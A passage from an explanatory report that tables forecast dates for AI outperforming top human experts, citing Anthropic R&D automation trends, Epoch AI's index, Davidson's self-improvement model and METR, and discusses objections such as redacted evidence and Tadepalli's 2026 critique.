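| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research and development AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July to December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

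All of the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. None of the methods in the table uses evolution's total compute as an input, so replacing 10^41 with 10^48 would not change any of the dates.

These forecasts also have weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research may not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because developers may struggle to collect data outside AI research. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Both objections could justify a later date,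 but neither depends on how much computation evolution performed.
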